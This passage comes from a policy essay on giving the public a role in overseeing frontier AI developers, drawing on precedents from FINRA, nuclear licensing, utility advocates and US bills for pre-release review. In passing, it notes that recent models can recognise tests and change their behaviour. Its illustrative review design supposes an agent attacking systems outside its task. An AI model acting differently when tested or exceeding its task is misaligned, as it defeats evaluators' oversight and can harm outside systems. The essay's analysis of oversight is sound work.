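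FINRA, which the planners use as their model, is a private organisation, but several legal rules stop it from simply serving the brokers it supervises. Most firms that deal with the public must join. Its board must have more public governors than industry governors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of its new rules, usually after inviting public comments. Firms can appeal against its penalties to the SEC and then to a court. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

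FINRA's "public" governors are people without close business ties to the industry, and the board itself plays a large part in choosing them. This makes them more like Anthropic's trustees than elected representatives. The public's main protection is the SEC, which Congress can question and instruct.

Without such an overseer, a developer might be able to refuse to join the Standards Authority, or leave when a standard became inconvenient, and the founding companies could write rules that favour them over smaller rivals. The companies did first want federal oversight, but Stan reports that the idea stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. Even an imperfect private body could start work before Congress could pass a law, and could at least give developers a common way to report accidents.

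*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) offers a stricter way to judge these promises. It tests six ways of governing AI, including the voluntary commitments of frontier developers, against requirements from political theory, and rates each as strong, adequate, strained or failing. An arrangement is legitimate only if the people subject to it are given public reasons they could reasonably accept. Accountability requires that outsiders can observe what a company does, that a competent body can make the company justify itself, and that this body can impose consequences.

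Rost considers voluntary commitments the weakest design among his six cases, but includes them because they are how the most capable models are governed. He gives his top rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of AI in medical devices, where companies must submit evidence before a sale and officials can order a recall.

Judged by the same conditions, the White House Accord does best on observation, because auditors may see things the public otherwise would not. It does not create a body to which developers must defend their decisions to train or release a model. It also sets no penalty for breaking it, and the consequences of doing so are uncertain. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a false public promise as deception, and California could penalise a large developer that had written the promise into its safety framework.

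Rost devised the framework and made all the ratings himself, and he acknowledges that another analyst could reach different conclusions. He also cannot say whether oversight of the most capable models is weak because the models are hard to understand or because companies designed weak rules. Better rules would solve only the second problem. Recent models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, so a developer could be open about its results and still mislead people by accident.

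### What a public stake would buy

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI industry. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, has supported a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies, The Business Times reports. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" to help workers move to new jobs. Kelly would pay for his fund with taxes on large companies' excess profits, digital advertising and AI use, so it would not need to own shares.

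One argument for a public fund is fairness. If AI systems do much of the work that people now do, more income will go to those who own the systems, and wages will support fewer people. A public fund could return some of that income to everyone. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, whether or not they work, but the dividend does not let them decide where companies drill.

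Ownership brings control only if the shares carry enough votes, and recent cases show how far the two can come apart.

| Holding | Claim on profits | Power over decisions |
|---|---|---|
| US government's stake in Intel, agreed in 2025 | About 10% | No board seat, and a promise to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| US government's "golden share" in US Steel, 2025 | None | A veto over certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters |
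| OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI | 26% | Appoints and removes every director |
| Half of Anthropic's Class A shares (hypothetical) | Half of whatever Class A shareholders receive | About 25% of votes on general matters, and no say over the trust's four directors |

Even a fund that owned every Class A share in Anthropic would have only 49.9 per cent of the general votes, so it could not outvote the founders. A law that gave half of each developer's shares to the public would therefore have to specify the class of share or change the companies' voting rules. A golden share would be a cheaper way to get a veto over dangerous releases, but it would raise no money for displaced workers.

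Buying half of a company worth $1 trillion would cost the government $500 billion. Taking that stake without payment would invite a lawsuit under the US constitution, which requires fair compensation when the government takes private property. Congress could instead require companies to pay a tax in newly issued shares, though the companies would probably challenge that too.

Someone would also have to cast the public's votes. If the president appointed the fund's managers, a 50 per cent stake would in practice give the president more power over the companies. In late 2026, that arrangement would have given half the votes in the leading developers to an administration that opposes slowing them down. An independent board could better resist political pressure, but it would raise the same questions as Anthropic's trust about who appoints and removes its members. People in other countries would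 get no dividends or votes.

A state that owns shares also has a reason to regulate the company lightly. Suppose a new safety rule would lower a developer's value by $40 billion. A government with half the shares would lose $20 billion on paper, and if it had promised the dividends to pensioners or unemployed workers, they might oppose the rule too. But a government also has to deal with the damage when a model disrupts hospitals, so it arguably has more reason than a private investor to want the model to be safe.

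Evidence from other industries is discouraging. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared publicly and privately owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke environmental laws more often and were less likely to be penalised. Many of the public ones belonged to cities, which may lack the money to comply or to pay a fine, so the results might not apply to a rich AI company. But they suggest officials find it hard to punish another part of government.

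The usual remedy, which the OECD recommends for state-owned companies, is to separate the officials who manage the shares from those who write and enforce the rules. Norway's oil fund goes further by spreading its money across thousands of companies, nearly all of them foreign, and limiting its stake in any one of them to 10 per cent. A fund that owned half of three or four American developers could not spread its risk like this, and its managers would be concerned with the same few share prices as the companies' founders.

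Kelly's taxes would create a weaker conflict of interest. The government would still collect more money if people used AI more, but it would not own an asset whose price falls when it announces an investigation.

Companies can also share their wealth without giving up control. In October, Anthropic announced a plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund that could give money to charities or support the company's mission in other ways, Bilanz reports. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic's leaders have also pledged 80 per cent of their own shares to charity. These gifts could do a lot of good, but the donors decide which causes get the money, and the people who benefit have no vote on how Anthropic develops its models.

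## How existing institutions could be changed

A company that appoints trustees or gives away shares still decides how much power outsiders get. Legislators could instead give the public a role in official procedures that every developer must follow. Cities and regulators have tried this since the 1950s with nuclear power, genetic research and electricity prices.

### Cambridge's review of genetic research

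In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms, known as recombinant DNA research. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. The city council had the power to regulate threats to public health. It asked for a three-month pause in the riskier experiments at the urging of the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, and later extended the pause.

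The city then appointed a review board of eight residents, including a structural engineer, a social worker and a nun who worked in a hospital. None of them did recombinant DNA research. They spent more than 100 hours over about four months questioning scientists on both sides. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under conditions somewhat stricter than the federal guidelines, and the council made those conditions law a month later.

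The residents had time, access to experts who disagreed, and a council that was ready to act on their advice. But they could only consider whether the laboratories endangered people in Cambridge. They had no say over what companies might later do with the technology, and their conditions did not apply to laboratories in other cities.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, adopted part of the idea in 1978. It required institutions that wanted its money for this work to put outsiders on the biosafety committees that review experiments. The rules now require at least two members who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the institution. However, the institution chooses them, and its staff can outvote them. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of committees for their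 minutes and reported that some seldom or never met. NIH did not require institutions to post minutes online until 2025.

### Nuclear licensing hearings

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives people a right to a hearing if a nuclear licence may affect their interests. Neighbours, campaign groups and local governments can join the case as parties, called intervenors, with rights to evidence and argument. A board, usually made up of one lawyer and two technical experts, hears the case. The losing side can appeal to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and then to a federal court.

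Intervenors have sometimes won. In January 1984 a board refused an operating licence for the nearly finished Byron nuclear plant in Illinois because it was not confident in the quality of the construction work. An appeal board ordered further hearings, where the owner had to prove that its contractors had done their work properly. The owner produced more evidence, and the plant got its licence later that year.

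The biggest weakness was that companies needed separate licences to build and run a plant, so the second hearing took place after they had spent most of the money. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost roughly $6 billion and never operated commercially, partly because the county refused to take part in an evacuation plan. Its opponents won, but electricity customers paid for the plant for decades. In 1989 the NRC began to let companies get a plant's site and design approved early and apply for a single licence to build and run it. People can now object before construction starts but have fewer chances to do so afterwards.

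Intervenors also have to pay their own costs, because Congress has long barred the NRC from funding them. To be admitted, they must state each objection precisely and support it with facts or expert opinion. Volunteers can find that hard without an engineer, and may not be able to afford one.

### Paid advocates before utility commissions

State utility commissions have dealt with the cost problem better. Most states have a consumer advocate, a public office whose lawyers and economists represent customers when a power company asks to charge more. The advocate can demand the company's documents, question its witnesses and appeal the commission's decision. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found in 2014 that commissions tended to allow power companies lower returns in states with an advocate. States with an advocate may also differ in other ways, so the advocate probably explains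 only part of the gap.

California also lets private groups that intervene claim their legal and expert fees if they made a "substantial contribution" to the commission's decision and could not easily have afforded the case. The power company pays the claim and recovers the money from its customers. But the group has to cover its fees first and may never get them back, and the commission decides the claims, including those from groups that have criticised it. A 2013 state audit found that the commission often missed the legal deadline for these decisions.

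The federal record is worse. Congress authorised an Office of Public Participation at the national energy regulator in 1978, with power to compensate intervenors, but the regulator did not open it until 2021. If Congress wanted a similar office for AI, it would be wise to write the office's budget and opening date into the law.

An advocate for the public on AI would have a harder job than one for electricity customers, who mostly want lower bills. Some people want a new model for their business or medical research, while others want nobody to build it. The advocate would need a way to find out what the public wants, or would end up arguing for their own opinions.

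### Technology assessment in Congress

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw it. For each study, OTA staff assembled a panel of scientists, companies and interest groups. The OTA published about 750 studies, but it had no power over companies, and Congress could ignore its work.

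Congress sometimes listened to its Office of Technology Assessment. In 1983 the office found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and five years later Congress banned most private employers from doing so. But major studies often took more than a year, and ordinary citizens had little part in them. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office, which cost about $22 million a year.

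The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. Its studies could help with slower-moving questions, such as how to measure loss of control or where to set a legal threshold. The office would also give legislators an alternative to the developers' own experts. But an 18-month study would come too late to help decide whether to release a particular model, because the developer would have replaced the model by then.

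### Britain's GM Nation debate

In the summer of 2003, Britain held a national debate called GM Nation on genetically modified (GM) crops. People attended more than 600 local meetings and returned about 37,000 questionnaires. More than half of the respondents said they did not want GM crops grown in Britain under any circumstances. However, respondents had chosen to take part, and a representative survey at the time found that a much larger share of people were undecided.

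The debate came too late to influence which crops companies developed, and shops had sold some GM food since 1996. The meetings also ended too early to consider the best evidence, because the results of large government-funded farm trials of the crops' effects on wildlife did not come out until October.

In March 2004 the government rejected a general ban on GM crops. It opposed growing the GM beet and oilseed rape that had done badly in the farm trials, and approved one type of GM maize with conditions. Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it within weeks, saying that the conditions made it uneconomic. Opponents got most of what they wanted, but the government had followed the trials more closely than the debate. A developer or government would repeat both of the debate's timing mistakes if it consulted people after an AI model was finished but before outsiders had tested it.

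### Bills for review before release

Several American politicians want the federal government to check frontier models before release. Most of their proposals cover what officials could do in much more detail than what the public could do.

| Proposal | What officials or judges could do | What the public could do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Board (Warner, Schatz and Kim) | Set binding standards and examine models at least 45 days before release | No role reported |
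| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | License outside assessors, and suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Comment on the rules |
| Cabinet-level agency (Sanders) | Monitor frontier AI and enforce a ban on superintelligence | No role reported, though experts would sit on an advisory board |
| FDA-style agency (El-Sayed) | Evaluate models before release | Depends on how closely it copied the FDA |
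| Anthropic's proposed bill | Ask a federal judge to halt a release | No role reported |

The Senate proposal is called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Its safety board would be part of the Commerce Department. Developers would have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. On 29 September Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected that it would give the board and the department too much authority, as Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports.

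A government can have early access to a model without having the power to stop its release. An earlier Warner bill would have given the National Security Agency 21 days to test a model before release. The law firm King & Spalding points out in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that release would not have depended on the agency finishing its tests, and that the bill had no process for settling disagreements about the results. The bill would, however, have created a public register of frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds a similar gap in another plan, under which a developer could release its model if the government evaluator missed a deadline. Reviews of this kind depend on the evaluator having enough staff to finish on time.

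The FRONTIER Act would give the public the clearest legal right, which is to comment on proposed rules. A new under secretary of commerce would invite public comments before making rules, and would have 180 days to write three of them, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. A court could overturn a rule if the under secretary ignored a significant comment on it. However, the public's right would cover only general rules, not decisions about particular models. The commerce secretary would hold the power to suspend development, which WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes.

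The most ambitious proposals are the agencies suggested by Bernie Sanders and Abdul El-Sayed. The Business Times says only that El-Sayed's would be similar to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. The FDA often consults committees of outside experts, many of which include a consumer representative, and people can speak at their public meetings. However, the FDA doesn't have to follow the committees' advice. In November 2020, ten of the 11 voting members of one committee voted against accepting the main evidence for the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm, and the other was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug seven months later.

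Senator Maria Cantwell's outline would let people challenge decisions that AI has influenced, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. This right seems aimed at people an AI system has harmed in, for example, hiring, health care or credit. It would help a rejected job applicant, but not someone who thinks a model is too dangerous to release.

Campaigners, too, have mostly asked for officials to have more power. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others. They called for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, and freedom for states to pass stricter laws. Their list of minimum requirements did not include a seat, a hearing or a paid advocate for the public.

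By early December, lawmakers still had no consensus on what a final bill should contain, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author. Her new version would add audits of AI systems that help to build their successors, which would cover work developers do long before a release. Adding a role for the public would be easier now, while the text is still open, than after a bill has passed.

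### Co-governance

*Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (Harvard Law Review, 2025) goes further than these bills, arguing that everyone should help govern AI because it will affect everyone. Under co-governance, people outside government share the authority to make decisions, have some control over the agenda, and stay involved for months or years.

The main example is Porto Alegre in Brazil, where residents decided how to spend more than a tenth of the city's yearly budget. Over 14,000 people, about 1 per cent of the population, took part each year and then checked whether the city had carried out their decisions. For AI, the article suggests citizens' assemblies, officials who act as links to communities, assemblies that examine the options before a vote, and a process similar to public comment on regulations. It does not work out how any of these would deal with an actual AI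 model.

Some of the suggestions also do not meet the article's own definition. People who comment on a regulation do not share in the decision or set the agenda, and their involvement usually ends once they submit the comment. The article presents the 2024 consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration as a sign that AI policy is already collaborative, but Aaronson and Moreno found that the resulting report did not show how comments had influenced it.

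Porto Alegre is also an imperfect model because the safety of an AI agent is harder for the public to observe. A resident knows whether her street floods and can see whether the city has built the drain, but she can't see whether an AI agent behaves safely, and the developer may have good reasons not to show her.

### The case against a new regulator

A new agency could write detailed rules that soon became outdated. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* therefore prefers guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which consults companies, revises its advice often and usually makes it voluntary. This approach suits problems that companies already want to solve, but it is weaker when following the advice would let a rival get ahead, which is the position developers say they are in.

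Existing US authorities mostly offer a remedy for harm that has already happened. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act after a developer has misled or harmed people, but no federal body has a clear legal duty to examine a frontier model before release. President Trump has nevertheless said that existing authorities are enough, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

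A regulator with power over model releases could also abuse it. Since the Supreme Court's ruling on the Federal Trade Commission in June, Congress may not be able to stop the president from dismissing the head of a new agency. A president could then press the agency to approve a friend's model or delay a critic's, which is a strong objection to giving one official the final word.

Cruz would prefer a role for "independent judges", and Senate negotiators have discussed using federal courts when the government wants to block a model. Anthropic has proposed something similar, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. An outside evaluator who found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department. The department would take the evidence to a federal judge, who would decide whether to halt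 the release. A judge is much harder to pressure than an agency head. But no other federal agency could stop a release, so if the department did nothing, a judge might never see the evidence. Giving a public advocate the right to bring the case would solve this problem.

Wiblin argues for drafting such a law now, even if it can't pass yet. He expects any future AI disaster to bring less informed legislators into the debate and make the public want to punish the companies. Officials who already had a carefully written bill would be less likely to pass a bad one in a hurry.

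### One design, step by step

This illustrative design borrows from these precedents, but no legislator has proposed it. Congress sets up a regulator and a separate public advocate, both funded by a levy on frontier developers. The law fixes the levy so that neither the developers nor the regulator can cut the advocate's budget. The regulator chooses 24 lay members by lot from volunteers. It pays and trains them and obtains their security clearances. After public comment, it also sets a risk threshold, which in this example is the ability of a model to break into well-defended networks without human help.

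A developer then plans to release an AI agent above the threshold.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer notifies the regulator and hands over its test results, incident records and outside evaluators' reports |
| 3 | The regulator publishes a summary of the agent's abilities, failures and safeguards, and describes what it has withheld |
| 3 to 20 | Anyone can comment, while the advocate and nine of the lay members study the restricted file |
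| 21 and 22 | The regulator holds a hearing, with one day in public and one behind closed doors |
| 24 | The lay members publish their recommendation and how they voted |
| 30 | The regulator approves the release, adds conditions or refuses, and answers the lay members and significant comments in writing |
| By 40 | The developer or the advocate can ask a federal appeals court to review the decision |

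Suppose that, according to the summary, the agent never attacked systems outside its task in 300 simulated runs. The advocate hires a statistician, who explains that zero failures in *n* independent runs shows only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For 300 runs, that limit is 1 per cent. If customers gave the agent a million similar tasks a month, the tests could not rule out 10,000 attacks a month. The developer replies that the simulations were designed to tempt the agent into such attacks, so ordinary tasks should cause far fewer.

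The statistician can say what the tests rule out, but not how many attacks the public should tolerate. The lay members vote 7 to 2 to recommend that only 500 vetted customers get the agent until it has completed 3,000 runs without an attack, which would lower the limit to 0.1 per cent. The regulator accepts the restriction but asks for only 2,000 runs, and has to explain in writing that it believes the last thousand would delay a useful product for little extra certainty. If the regulator had ignored the statistician, the advocate could have asked the court to send the decision back. The judges would decide only whether the regulator had followed the law and given adequate reasons, not how dangerous the agent was.

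Under the five tests, the design does well on capacity, because the lay members have time, pay and expert help. It also does well on the answer test. It passes the information test for the nine people who see the file, but only partly for everyone else, who must rely on a summary. It has some effect, but a limited one, because the lay members only advise and a regulator determined to approve every model could learn to write reasons that survive in court.

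The process can influence a model's release, but it comes too late to influence the training run. The regulator could also require developers to notify it before giving their own staff an agent that meets the same threshold. It could hold a separate hearing before each large training run, with the same advocate and lay members.

### Speed

The developer at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI uses to compare models across many tests, has changed about every seven weeks. A 60-day comment period, which is common for federal rules, would last longer than a typical lead of 49 days. The 30-day review above would take up about 60 per cent of that lead, and the 45 days in the Warner bill would take up more than 90 per cent.

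A review can overlap with work that the developer has to do anyway. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about four weeks after it concluded that the model might have critical cyber abilities. If a 30-day review had begun the day after that conclusion, it would have delayed the launch by less than a week. But OpenAI was still strengthening its safeguards during those weeks, so the lay members would have been judging a file that kept changing.

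Standing panels also save time, because security clearances alone can take months, but the workload would be heavy. If five developers each submitted four models a year, the regulator would hold 20 reviews. With nine of the 24 members on each, the average member would sit on seven or eight. If each review took eight working days, members would serve about 60 days a year, so they would need good pay and the right to return to their jobs. The time commitment would also put many people off volunteering.

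The regulator could save the most time by settling general questions in advance, as the NRC does with reactor designs. For example, it could hold a full hearing to decide how many clean runs an agent needs, and later reviews would only have to check whether each agent had completed them. But while reactors of the same design behave alike, a new AI model may have abilities that nobody considered when writing the rule. The regulator would then need to reopen the rule, so reviews would be slowest for the models that most needed a thorough one.

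The law also has to specify what happens if the regulator misses its deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an understaffed regulator could let models through before finishing its review, but if the developer has to keep waiting, officials can block a model by doing nothing. The law could allow one extension of 15 days, with published reasons, and then let either side ask a judge to decide. This would limit the delay, but the judge would have little time to understand a technical question before ruling on it.

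### Secrecy

The regulator can't publish all its evidence about a dangerous model, because some of it would help an attacker. Other institutions already let outsiders see secrets under strict conditions. In a 1977 case about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission appeal board decided that intervenors could see relevant parts of the security plan if they had a qualified expert and obeyed a protective order. Britain uses security-cleared lawyers called special advocates when the government relies on secret evidence, for instance in some deportation cases.

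Once special advocates have seen secret evidence, they usually can't discuss it with the person they represent, so they may miss a mistake that the person would have noticed. A public advocate on AI would have a similar problem, because they couldn't discuss developers' secret information with the public. An outside engineer might know that a safeguard has a flaw, but the advocate couldn't tell her that the developer was relying on it.

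Security vetting would also make the lay members less representative, because it tends to exclude people with heavy debts, recent drug use or close relatives in certain countries. The Supreme Court ruled in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that decisions about clearances belong to the executive branch, so a president might be able to remove a troublesome member by withdrawing their clearance. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring clearances only for government secrets and letting members see a company's trade secrets under an ordinary confidentiality order.

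Too much secrecy also causes problems. In August, five Democratic senators, including Warner, complained about the government's "opaque standards" for judging whether a model threatens national security (Senator Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In their letter, they warned that customers may switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process can suddenly cut off access to American ones (Senator Schiff's office, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Publishing the thresholds, the timetable and a summary of each decision would address much of that complaint without revealing how to attack anything, though people outside the process would still have to trust the nine who saw the file.

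### Competition

Developers may say that a review would drive them abroad or let their rivals catch up. They have less reason to move if the law applies to every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, because avoiding the review would then mean giving up American customers. The EU's AI Act applies this way in Europe.

Cambridge's experience shows that a city can impose strict conditions on a new technology and still keep the industry. Some scientists feared that the city's rules would drive research away, but biotechnology companies began to settle there within a few years, and the city is now one of the industry's main centres. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were probably the main attraction, so the industry's growth there does not prove that the rules helped.

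If a developer trains its next model while the regulator reviews the current one, a 30-day review delays each release by 30 days, but the delays don't add up. After ten releases, the developer is 30 days behind, not 300. The delays would add up if each training run had to wait for a hearing. Hearings before training would give the public the most influence, but they would also delay developers the most.

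Smaller companies could suffer too, because a large developer can more easily pay for lawyers and extra tests. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would spare most of them, and the levy could rise with revenue. A small company that built a dangerous model would still have to go through the same process as OpenAI, and should, because the company's size would not make the model any safer.

The hardest cases are outside the regulator's reach. A Chinese company can publish a model for anyone to download, and an American regulator could punish businesses that use it but could not withdraw the model. If the law covered only sales, an American developer could also keep a powerful model for its own research or run it abroad. Extending the review to internal use would address some of these cases within the United States, if inspectors could detect violations. Restraining a foreign rival willing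 to accept more risk would still require an agreement with its government.
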